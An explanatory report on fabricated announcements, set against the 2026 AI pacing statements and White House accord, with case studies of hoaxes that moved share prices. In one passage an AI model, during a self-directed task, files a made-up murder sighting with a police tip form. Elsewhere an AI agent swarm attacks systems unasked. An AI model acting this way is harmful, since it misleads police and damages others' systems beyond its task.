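# Fabricated announcements as a threat to AI coordination and markets

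## What is a fabricated announcement, and which AI agreements could one disturb?

A fabricated announcement is a false statement presented as the word of a company, official or government that did not make it. It can be a press release, a social media post, a regulatory filing or a voice recording. People have long forged announcements, mostly to move share prices, embarrass someone or mislead a rival state. The forger relies on people's trust in the supposed speaker rather than on argument, so the deception lasts as long as people believe the speaker made the statement.

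Forgers can now also fabricate announcements about artificial intelligence. A few companies build the most capable models, known as frontier models. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (largely through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Nvidia sells the chips used to train most of these models. When the chief executive of one of these companies talks about slowing or speeding up AI development, investors, lawmakers and rival developers listen. In 2026 these executives began to talk seriously about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier models, alone or by agreement. So far the talk has led to a petition, several essays, a voluntary pact with the White House and some loosely reported understandings between the United States and China.

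### Forgeries, rumours and misleading truths

In a hypothetical case, a false claim spreads that OpenAI has restarted work on a model it had paused for safety reasons. If the claim appears on an account that copies OpenAI's name and logo, it is a fabricated announcement, because readers take it for OpenAI's own word. If traders repeat it as something people are hearing, without attributing it to anyone, it is a rumour. If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that work would restart once certain safeguards were ready, and a newspaper headline dropped the condition, the newspaper has misreported a real remark. If OpenAI itself posted the claim, or worded an accurate post so that most readers would draw the wrong conclusion, the statement is real but misleading.

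A forgery, a rumour, a misreport and a misleading real statement look much alike to someone glancing at a phone, but they differ in who can correct them. OpenAI can disown a forged announcement in its name in one sentence, because it knows whether it made the statement. A rumour is harder to deny, because many companies refuse on principle to comment on rumours, and a useful denial has to say whether the work is going on. A misreport needs a correction from the newspaper. Nobody can disown a real statement that misleads, and proof of its origin doesn't help, because it did come from its apparent source. Much of the price movement on AI news in 2026 followed true statements, rumours or misreports, so it is limited evidence about forgeries, which might fool people for a shorter or longer time than these did.

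Real cases can be hard to classify as fabricated or genuine. On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "just announced" that China would not obstruct AI in any way. Stan (2026) pointed out in *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* that Trump did not say where Xi had said this. In the same post Trump wrote that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because permitting was too difficult in the United States. Google had said the week before that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish data centre sites, but Trump cited no Google statement giving that reason.

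Neither claim is a forgery, because the post was Trump's own and nobody posed as Xi or Google. But the first claim attributed an announcement to another head of state and gave readers no way to look it up, and the second attached an unsupported motive to a real announcement. A reader who saw only a summary ("Xi says China won't restrain AI") would be about as badly off as one who had seen a forged communiqué.

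### Channels and makers

The simplest method is impersonation, in which the forger sends the message from a channel they control that looks like the real speaker's, such as an account with one letter changed or a copied website. Anyone can catch this by checking the address, but few people do when they see the message in a screenshot.

A forger can also use an intermediary that publishes other organizations' statements. Companies pay newswires to send their press releases to newsrooms and trading desks, and they file documents with securities regulators. Someone who poses as a company to a newswire or in a regulator's filing system can publish a false statement through a trusted source. In a hijacked channel, an intruder publishes the false statement through a real official account, newswire login or website, so checking the address does not expose the forgery.

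Synthetic voice and video, which software generates to imitate a particular person, can be combined with these methods. A cloned voice still has to reach people through a channel such as a phone call, a lookalike account or a hijacked one, but it gives them a reason to keep believing the message when the channel looks a little odd.

People who fabricate announcements differ mainly in how long they need the lie to last. A profit-seeker needs only a few minutes, because they buy or sell beforehand, publish, and close the position while the price is still wrong. Exposure an hour later does them little harm unless investigators trace the trade. A prankster wants an audience and often admits the hoax. An activist may impersonate a company and announce what the activist thinks it should do, so that the company has to say publicly that it won't. The activist therefore wants the hoax to be exposed.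 A state may want the target never to find out, so that another government or company keeps acting on the message. Fabricated news about slowing AI could suit any of them. Someone betting against chip shares could use it, as could campaigners for or against a halt, or a government that wants its rival's developers to slow down.

An AI system can also send a false report without being given such a motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, filled in a Philadelphia police tip form with a made-up sighting near an unsolved homicide. The tip falls outside the definition because it purported to come from a witness, not an official, and it was flagged as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic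 AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October and that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

### The petition and the summer lull

A forged statement about an agreement is easier to expose when the agreement has a published text, binding terms and outside verification. Readers can compare the forgery's wording with the published text. Binding terms make a false report that a party has withdrawn less believable, because the party would have something to lose by withdrawing. If outsiders can check whether the parties comply, people can settle a false report of cheating without relying on the accused party's denial. Most AI arrangements in 2026 have a published text but lack binding terms and outside verification.

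The earliest is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signatories. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

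The statement is written and public. It binds nobody, because it is a request to a government and no signatory promises to slow anything. There is nothing yet to verify, and the signatories say that the tools for frontier-wide pacing do not exist. The statement is also not the position of any company. The website carries 76 personal comments, with a note that people made them in a personal capacity. But the signatories include a chief executive and several chief scientists, so a careless reporter could turn "OpenAI's chief scientist signed" into "OpenAI agreed."

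John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in one of those comments that he signed because the document "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Rivals who privately want to slow down may each keep racing because none is sure the others want to slow down too. A public list of names partly removes that uncertainty, but only as long as people trust that the names are real.

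By August several developers had slowed down, each on its own. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, observed on 19 August that there were no formal agreements to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and OpenAI was pausing development of some models, a step it called "pacing", while it worked through possible misalignment (behaviour at odds with its developers' intentions). Siegler added that cynics would say the labs wanted to shut out competitors, wanted to curb wild spending as they raced to go public, or had run short of computing power.

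The companies adopted these pauses unilaterally and could end them at any time, and outsiders knew of them mainly from the companies' own posts. A forged post announcing the end of a pause would have looked much like the genuine posts that announced its start.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that turned the general idea into a plan. It gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over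 the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both training and finished models. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some forms of this coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

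Of the three steps, only the embedded evaluators are a commitment, and only Anthropic has made it. The other two are proposals to people who had not accepted them. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for verifiability. They differ from a promise because, if someone forged an announcement that Anthropic had dropped its safeguards, people working inside the company but paid by another organisation could contradict it. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay also outlines possible legislation based on five principles, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and describes steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them.

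Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting model training. He considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but says that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". By the autumn, the same word covered a request for tools that did not yet exist (the employees' statement), an actual pause on particular models (OpenAI in August) and slower progress without a halt (Amodei). This range of meanings gives a forger many genuine phrases to use and makes it easy for an honest reporter to make mistakes.

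The replies came quickly and were mostly remarks. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Musk answered Amodei's social media post by saying that Amodei was "right", and Altman spoke to the magazine *Fortune* about the state of AI regulation and standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes both men as responding favourably, but neither response was a company commitment. TechRadar's article nonetheless describes the three men as "apparently" aligned in calling for development to slow down. That is a fair summary of the mood, but it goes somewhat further than Musk's one word supports.

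Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China on AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. On Monday 14 September, a day when AI-related shares fell, he called fears about AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax. After Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition".

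People outside government were suspicious too. Karpf objects that the industry should not regulate itself, and that the man proposing to pace the race runs the company that is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that he had leaned towards thinking the calls for a slowdown were purely performative. The objection that matters most for a forger is Strand's doubt that restrictions would hold, because slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

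In September it also became harder to dismiss a statement about AI as implausible. Within a few days, a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, told the BBC there was a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future without a slowdown, the head of a leading AI company asked for limits on his own industry, and the president of the United States called himself "the Hoax Buster", according to Stan's headline. All of these statements were genuine. Readers often reject a forgery because it sounds unlike anything the speaker would say, but that instinct is not much use when genuine statements are this surprising.

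### The White House accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September 2026, the same companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general; an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to adopt it.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers are not on the list.

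The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they stay aligned, and make sure the models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess it. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other layers and see that the company fixes the problems they find. The accord does not limit the speed of AI development, so describing it as an agreement to slow AI would be misreporting it.

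Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement and only mentions that laws or regulations might follow. People in the room read it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and gave Trump the credit. Basu's interpretation is that Sacks treated the matter as finished. Both remarks are real, but each on its own gives a quite different idea of what the companies expect to happen next.

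Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, talked about the pact in public before anyone had released its text, and Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, were already asking how it would be enforced. For part of that day, outsiders had only their remarks to go on. Trump then published the text himself as an attachment on Truth Social. Mascellino counts two pages, one of them signatures, while Basu calls it a one-page pact. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

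All three journalists were reporting honestly on the same agreement, and the differences are trivial. But because of them, a second version with a slightly different title or length would not have seemed odd to anyone that evening. Such a version would be easier to spot now, because the American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, keeps a copy of the agreement, and Amodei's November essay links to it.

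The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies since September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held an independent board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

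These dates again became public in stages. The news site Semafor reported them first, citing an unnamed administration official, and the White House posted its statement that evening on an X account called Rapid Response 47. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the statement, which also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The post therefore carried both a timetable for AI safety and an official reassurance about encryption, and an intruder with access to the account could have posted a false reversal of either.

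No one was verifying compliance with the accord in early December, because the auditors who are to do so need not be in place until the end of the month. Until they report, the public has only each company's word that it is complying.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's answer

The accord does not address the pace of AI development, which OpenAI took up on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed each one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published two days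 after the proposal, discusses OpenAI's wish to pace development alongside Amodei's November essay.

Pachocki suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The more probability the model gives to the words that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Anthropic published its own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. In Kaplan's view, a cap on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward and can become more capable without predicting text any better.

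OpenAI has made a written proposal and Kaplan has sent a partly sceptical written reply, but there is no agreement. Kaplan's objection about gaming also bears on trust, because if companies did settle on a number, each would have to believe the numbers the others published, including those for models that nobody outside the company can use. No outside body was checking those numbers when Kaplan replied, less than a week after OpenAI's proposal.

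### What the United States and China said in Shenzhen

Agreements between governments are the least documented. In September the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, which Amodei's November essay welcomes in a footnote. In November Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed and gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". These accounts are compatible but not the same, because the two governments would have to design guardrails together, while either could endorse human control as a principle and then do nothing about it.

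The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Bessent did make the remark, but an outsider cannot tell whether the agreement exists in the form he described. The leaders may have agreed to it aloud and deliberately left it out of the documents, or Bessent may have described a vaguer exchange in firmer terms.

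The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI has the widest reach of these agreements and is the least documented. Nobody has published its terms, and public accounts mention no inspection. Anyone can check a forged post about the White House accord against the accord's text, but a minister's forged remark about what Trump and Xi agreed could be checked only against other remarks, and the genuine ones already disagree.

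## What have forged announcements done to share prices?

Share prices show, minute by minute, how far traders believed a forged announcement and when they stopped. The best-documented forgeries concern company news, explosions and bitcoin. The record for AI is shorter and includes a false notice in 2023 about an investment in OpenAI and a 2026 rumour about RSA encryption. The comparison below covers eight cases from outside AI, with times in New York time.

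| Case | Channel | False claim | Size of move | Minutes from claim to first denial | Reversal | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 25 August 2000 | Forged press release on a newswire | Accounting investigation, chief executive gone, profit now a loss | −59% in 16 minutes | 59 | Complete by the close | 44 months in prison; about $353,000 repaid; $102,642 penalty |
| Audience, 29 January 2013 | Lookalike Twitter account of a research firm | Justice Department fraud investigation | −28% | 166 (11 after the fall began) | About 98% by 2:38 pm | Indictment; injunction and $217 |
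| Sarepta, 30 January 2013 | Lookalike account of another research firm | Regulator seized drug trial papers | −16% | 375 | About 80% by 11:23 am | Same defendant and judgment |
| White House, 23 April 2013 | Hijacked Associated Press account | Two explosions, president injured | Dow −1% in about 3 minutes | 5 | Complete within minutes | Hacker group claimed it; regulator looked into it |
| Eli Lilly, 10 November 2022 | Lookalike Twitter account with a paid badge | Insulin is now free | −4% the next day, cause unclear | Under 120 | About a fifth by the next trading day | None known |
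| Pentagon, 22 May 2023 | False image on social media | Explosion near the Pentagon | S&P 500 −0.3% | About 20 | Quick rebound | None known |
| Bitcoin funds, 9 January 2024 | Hijacked account of the US markets regulator | Regulator approved bitcoin funds | +2.7%, then −5.8% | 15 | More than complete | 14 months in prison for one conspirator |
| Tariff pause, 7 April 2025 (misreporting, not forgery) | X accounts, then CNBC and Reuters | Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause | S&P 500 up about 8% from its low | 22 | Nearly complete | None known |

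### Forged notices about single companies

In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old who had recently left a job at the press release distributor Internet Wire, was losing money on a bet that shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, would fall. He had sold 3,000 borrowed shares at about $80 each, hoping to buy them back for less, a trade known as short selling. By 24 August the price had passed $113 and he was down more than $97,000. That evening, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, he used an alias and a college computer to email Internet Wire a forged press release announcing that the regulator was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the company's chief executive had resigned and that it would restate a profit as a loss.

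Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning. The SEC (2000) dates the collapse from 10:13, when a news service ran a headline taken from the release. The forgery had by then been on a newswire for 43 minutes with no recorded effect. In the 16 minutes after the headline, traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price fell from $103.94 to $43, which cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after learning from Emulex that the release was false. The shares closed at $105.75, slightly above their price before the collapse.

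Jakob profited from both the fall in the share price and its recovery. He bought back his borrowed shares just before the halt, for a profit of more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 shares, which he sold three days later for a profit of $186,000. The second trade depended on the hoax failing, and it earned more than three times as much as the first. He pleaded guilty, and the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records a sentence of 44 months in prison. A civil court also ordered him to give up about $353,000 in gains, avoided losses and interest, and to pay a penalty of $102,642.

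James Alan Craig, a trader in Scotland, did something similar without a newswire and made much less money. The SEC (2015, press release 2015-254) charged him over false tweets from accounts that resembled those of two well-known research firms. He had copied the logo of Muddy Waters Research, used a handle easily mistaken for the firm's, and invented the name "Conrad Block" to suggest its founder, Carson Block.

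The SEC's complaint (2015) gives the times. Craig's first tweet, at 11:44 am on 29 January 2013, claimed that the Justice Department was investigating Audience, a maker of noise suppression technology, for fraud. He posted seven more by 1:09 pm. Trading picked up only at about 2:19 pm, and the share price then fell from $12.35 to $8.87. Nasdaq's automatic safeguard halted trading at 2:22. At 2:30 the real Muddy Waters called the tweets a hoax, and by 2:38 the shares were trading at an average of $12.28.

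The next day Craig posed as Citron Research and tweeted that the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, had seized trial papers from the drug company Sarepta. Sarepta's shares dropped from $29.30 to $24.50 within minutes, then recovered most of the loss, reaching about $28.32 by 11:23 am, eight minutes after the first tweet. The company did not respond until about 5:30 pm, six hours later, when it noted only that it might be subject to market rumours and did not comment on them.

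Craig bought shares too late, about ten minutes after each fall began, and made only about $9 on Audience and $88 on Sarepta. In July he used the false Muddy Waters account again to claim that the authorities were investigating Intuitive Surgical, a maker of surgical robots, but the price did not react. This may have been because the real Muddy Waters had already exposed the account, or because Intuitive Surgical was a much larger company than Audience. A federal grand jury indicted Craig, according to the Department of Justice's *Scottish Citizen Indicted For Twitter-Based Stock Manipulation Scheme*. In the civil case he consented to a judgment without admitting the allegations, and he had to pay $217, according to the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig* (2019).

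### Explosions, free insulin and bitcoin

At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (Silverstein, 2013) puts the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, at 14,697.15 at 1:08 and 14,548.58 at 1:10, a fall of 1%. Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* show a three-minute plunge that briefly took $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, a broader index. Newsday (2013) reported that the S&P fell and recovered in about five seconds, which doesn't fit the other records.

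The Associated Press denied the report at 1:12 (Associated Press, 2013). The Dow had stopped falling about two minutes earlier. Traders may have noticed that no other news organisation was reporting explosions at a building as closely watched as the White House, or they may have seen AP staff warning people on their own accounts. Crude oil had also fallen and then recovered, and money had moved into US government bonds. According to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), users retweeted the message about 4,000 times before Twitter suspended the account, and the main indexes later recovered to trade higher on the day. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, according to NBC News' *AP Twitter Hijack Leads to Stock-Market Plunge*.

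A false image had a smaller effect ten years later. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of smoke spread with a claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. Many observers thought an AI system had generated the picture. The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks* traces it from Facebook to Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge, and reports that the S&P 500 fell about 0.3% just after 10 am. Government bonds and gold rose briefly. The New Arab (2023) quoted a journalist who complained that one of the accounts looked at first glance like a genuine Bloomberg news feed and carried a badge anyone could buy.

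Kertscher found that local authorities debunked the claim within 20 minutes, and the index rebounded. This is a borderline case of a fabricated announcement, because the image showed an invented event and most of the people who shared it did so in their own names. The fall was also close in size to one that can happen on an ordinary morning, so Snopes (2023) was right to say only that the photo "may have" caused it.

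The Eli Lilly case is better known but is even weaker evidence of a price effect. At 1:36 pm on 10 November 2022, an account with Lilly's name and logo and a verification badge, which Twitter had just begun selling, announced that insulin was now free. Becker's Hospital Review's *Eli Lilly lost billions after fake Twitter account promotes free insulin* reports that the company responded within two hours and had lost about $22 billion in market value by the next day. 340B Report says the shares fell from about $360 to $346 within 20 minutes of the tweet.

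That last timing looks wrong. Buntz (2022), in *Lilly stock dips after fake Twitter profile makes bogus insulin announcement*, reports a fall of about 4% to $352.36 on Friday 11 November. The shares must have closed at about $367 on Thursday, which rules out a lasting fall to $346 that afternoon. The drop came the day after the tweet, when Lilly had already disowned it. If traders had believed the tweet and then learned it was fake, the price should have recovered, but by midday on Monday it had regained only about a fifth of the loss.

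Fortune (2022) noted at the time that nobody could be sure how much of the fall was due to the post. The same article described a fall of more than 5% in shares of Lockheed Martin, an arms maker, after another paid-for account impersonated it and claimed to have stopped some weapons sales. Both companies' shares may have fallen for other reasons, so the two cases may not show a pattern. Some investors may also have reacted to the public argument about insulin prices that the hoax started, in which case the hoax would have affected the share price even if nobody believed it.

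At 4:11 pm on 9 January 2024, intruders used the official X account of the SEC, the US markets regulator, to announce falsely that it had approved funds that hold bitcoin and trade like shares. They had persuaded a phone company to move the number linked to the account to their own device. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair, denied the announcement from his own account at 4:26, and SEC staff regained enough control to post a correction from the official account at 4:42, according to the SEC (2024). Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 before the post to just under $48,000 after it, fell to about $45,200 after the denial, and was at $46,150 by 6:15 pm, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in Value the Markets' *SEC chair denies a bitcoin ETF has been approved*.

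Here the price fell below where it had started. Buyers who had expected approval that week may have read the denial as bad news, or traders who had borrowed to buy may have had to sell. The regulator's real approval came the next day. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months* reports the prison sentence of Eric Council Jr., who made the fake identity card that the group used to take over the phone number and was paid in bitcoin.

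### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

The largest price shock followed a headline that probably nobody forged deliberately. At about 8:30 am on Monday 7 April 2025, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs announced the week before. Hassett answered that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide". Nearly two hours later, a headline was circulating that Hassett had said Trump was considering such a pause for every country except China.

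The first known post on X came at 10:11 from Hammer Capital, an anonymous account with fewer than 700 followers that morning. Counts of 1,000 or more in other reports probably include followers it gained from the attention that followed. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, found that the market had started climbing at 10:09. Hammer Capital later wrote that trading desks had been sending the headline round at that time and that the account was repeating "what the market was reacting to".

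At 10:12 an account called T3 Live posted the same words, and a CNN reporter on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange heard cheering. At 10:13 the headline reached "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. Its owner had looked for the story on the main newswires without finding it. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* quotes the owner's explanation to The Wall Street Journal: "Given the market movement (+4.5%), I deemed the headline reliable".

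Presenters at CNBC, the financial television channel, were trying to explain the same market movement. Carl Quintanilla told viewers that "we can go with this headline", and a colleague immediately added that they were still trying to source it. NBC News puts the first mention at about 10:14, and CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reports that the presenters were reading it by 10:15. Less than a minute later, CNBC showed the headline in a banner that didn't mention the doubt. investingLive's *The Hassett comment that turned around markets likely didn't happen* pointed out, while the headline was still spreading, that some people had cited CNBC as the source before CNBC mentioned the claim.

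Reuters sent its alert at 10:19 and credited CNBC, but two Reuters journalists told The Desk (*Reuters publishes false report on Trump tariffs*, 2025) that the agency had taken the information from the Walter Bloomberg account and waited to send it until CNBC had aired a similar report. If so, Reuters treated CNBC as a second source when both sources were repeating the same posts. Reuters' withdrawal notice (2025) mentions only the CNBC headline.

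At 10:33 CNBC's Washington correspondent reported that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had called the claim "fake news". The White House's Rapid Response 47 account followed at 10:38, and Reuters withdrew its report at 12:28 pm. *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) puts the White House's denial an hour after the Walter Bloomberg post, but the logged times show a gap of 20 minutes.

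Estimates of how far stocks moved on the false tariff-pause report range from 3.5% to 8%, largely because they use different starting points. The Desk reported that the S&P 500 climbed nearly 3.5%, which fits a comparison of its high with Friday's close. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) counts an 8% swing in about 30 minutes. Stocks had been down 2% to 4% before the headline, so that figure must run from the morning's low to its high. The Dow went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800 and back to a loss of 629, according to the Associated Press text in NewsNation's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*. Dow Jones Market Data, cited in NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*, measured a $2.4 trillion swing between 10:08 and 10:18. Reuters made the claim more credible when it sent its alert a minute later, but most of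 the buying had already happened.

This may have been misreporting. In the real interview, the host asked Hassett about a 90-day pause and he didn't answer the question, so somebody seems to have turned it into his statement. But if the headline's first author knew Hassett hadn't said it, the headline was a fabricated announcement. Nobody has identified that author. A screenshot of what looked like a Goldman Sachs note carrying the headline also circulated, but the bank told NBC News that it had searched its email and found no evidence that the note was authentic. The person behind Hammer Capital acknowledged trading on the swing but denied making up the headline.

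On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day pause on some tariffs for all countries except China, two days after the White House had called the idea fake news.

### Why prices move before anyone checks

A trader who buys on an unverified headline is not necessarily gullible. Suppose true news would move a share by 10%, and a trader who acts on a false claim loses 0.5% in getting out again. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting at once earns, on average and in per cent,

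10p − 0.5(1 − p).

This is above zero when 10.5p is greater than 0.5, or when p is greater than about 4.8%. A trader who is 95% sure the headline is false still comes out very slightly ahead, on average, by trading on it.

Checking first avoids the loss but takes time. If half the move is over by the time the trader confirms the claim, checking earns 5p on average, and buying at once is better when 10p − 0.5(1 − p) is greater than 5p, or p is above about 9%. If faster rivals take the whole move before the trader finishes checking, checking earns nothing, and the 4.8% threshold applies again. The trader can also buy first and make the phone call afterwards.

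Only the first buyers risk losing just 0.5%. Once the share has risen by x%, a late buyer gains only 10 − x if the claim is true, and loses x + 0.5 if it is false and the price falls all the way back. Buying is then profitable on average when p is greater than (x + 0.5)/10.5. This threshold is about 24% after a 2% rise and about 52% after a 5% rise. So a price should jump on almost any claim that might matter, then stall at a level that reflects how likely traders think the claim is. The tariff headline and the bitcoin post both announced something that many investors already thought likely, and both events happened within two days. When a forged claim is one that people already half expect, its perceived probability starts well above the threshold.

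This model doesn't explain why Emulex fell by 59%, since selling at $43 made sense only for someone nearly certain that the news was true. Some of those sellers probably weren't weighing probabilities.

Software does some of the buying and selling in such minutes. NBC News explained the speed of the tariff rally by noting that many investors use algorithms that read headlines for signals to buy or sell, but it had no trading records showing how much of the rally came from them. These algorithms can react before a person finishes reading a headline, which leaves other traders less time in which checking it is useful. Programs that react to price movements can then add to the move without reading the headline.

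People who relay a claim tend to add to its credibility without adding evidence. Emulex is the clearest example, because the release had no visible effect until a news service published it under its own name. On 7 April 2025 the process became circular. The price rose on the headline, the Walter Bloomberg account took the rise as proof of the headline, CNBC repeated the headline to explain the rise, and Reuters cited CNBC. The rise was poor evidence, because a price can start to rise when traders think a headline has only a few per cent chance of being true, and it showed only that other people had seen the headline, which the account's owner already knew.

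Quintanilla had been through something similar before. SUNY Poly's *Paper on financial ‘Fake News’ the Most Downloaded* (2018) describes the day a website imitating Bloomberg's carried a story of a $31 billion bid for Twitter. Twitter's shares jumped nearly 8%, Quintanilla was among the journalists who shared the news, and within five minutes he was telling viewers that the site was a hoax. Brigada and Pratt, who studied the trading, found that the shares reacted to the false story first and the options on them only after a delay, which differs from what many studies of genuine news have found. (An option is a contract to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price.)

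Forged announcements move prices more when liquidity is thin. A market is liquid when many people stand ready to buy or sell near the current price, so that one large order hardly changes it. When many sellers meet few buyers, the price has to fall a long way to attract more. Traders exchanged only about 77,900 Audience shares on the day before the hoax, against more than 840,000 on the day itself. Dealers also have good reason to withdraw their offers in a sudden fall, since the sellers may know more than they do. A normally liquid market can therefore become thin for the few minutes that matter to a forger.

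### Who loses when the price recovers

Investors who sell during a dip keep their losses even if the price recovers within the hour. Jakob's hoax cost investors nearly $110 million, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, although the shares ended the day above their pre-plunge price of $103.94. In the Craig case, the SEC estimated that investors in Audience and Sarepta lost about $1.5 million by selling hundreds of thousands of shares during two dips that lasted minutes.

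An investor with 100 Emulex shares might have left a stop order, an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. In a fast fall, the order can execute far below that level because it sells at whatever price is available. If the shares had sold at $50, the investor would have received $5,000 for a holding worth $10,575 by the close. Investors who borrowed to buy shares can lose money in a similar way, because their brokers can sell their holdings when the price drops, and so can traders who believe the news and choose to sell. In a sudden rise such as the tariff rally, the losers are the people who bought near the top, including short sellers who rushed to cut their losses.

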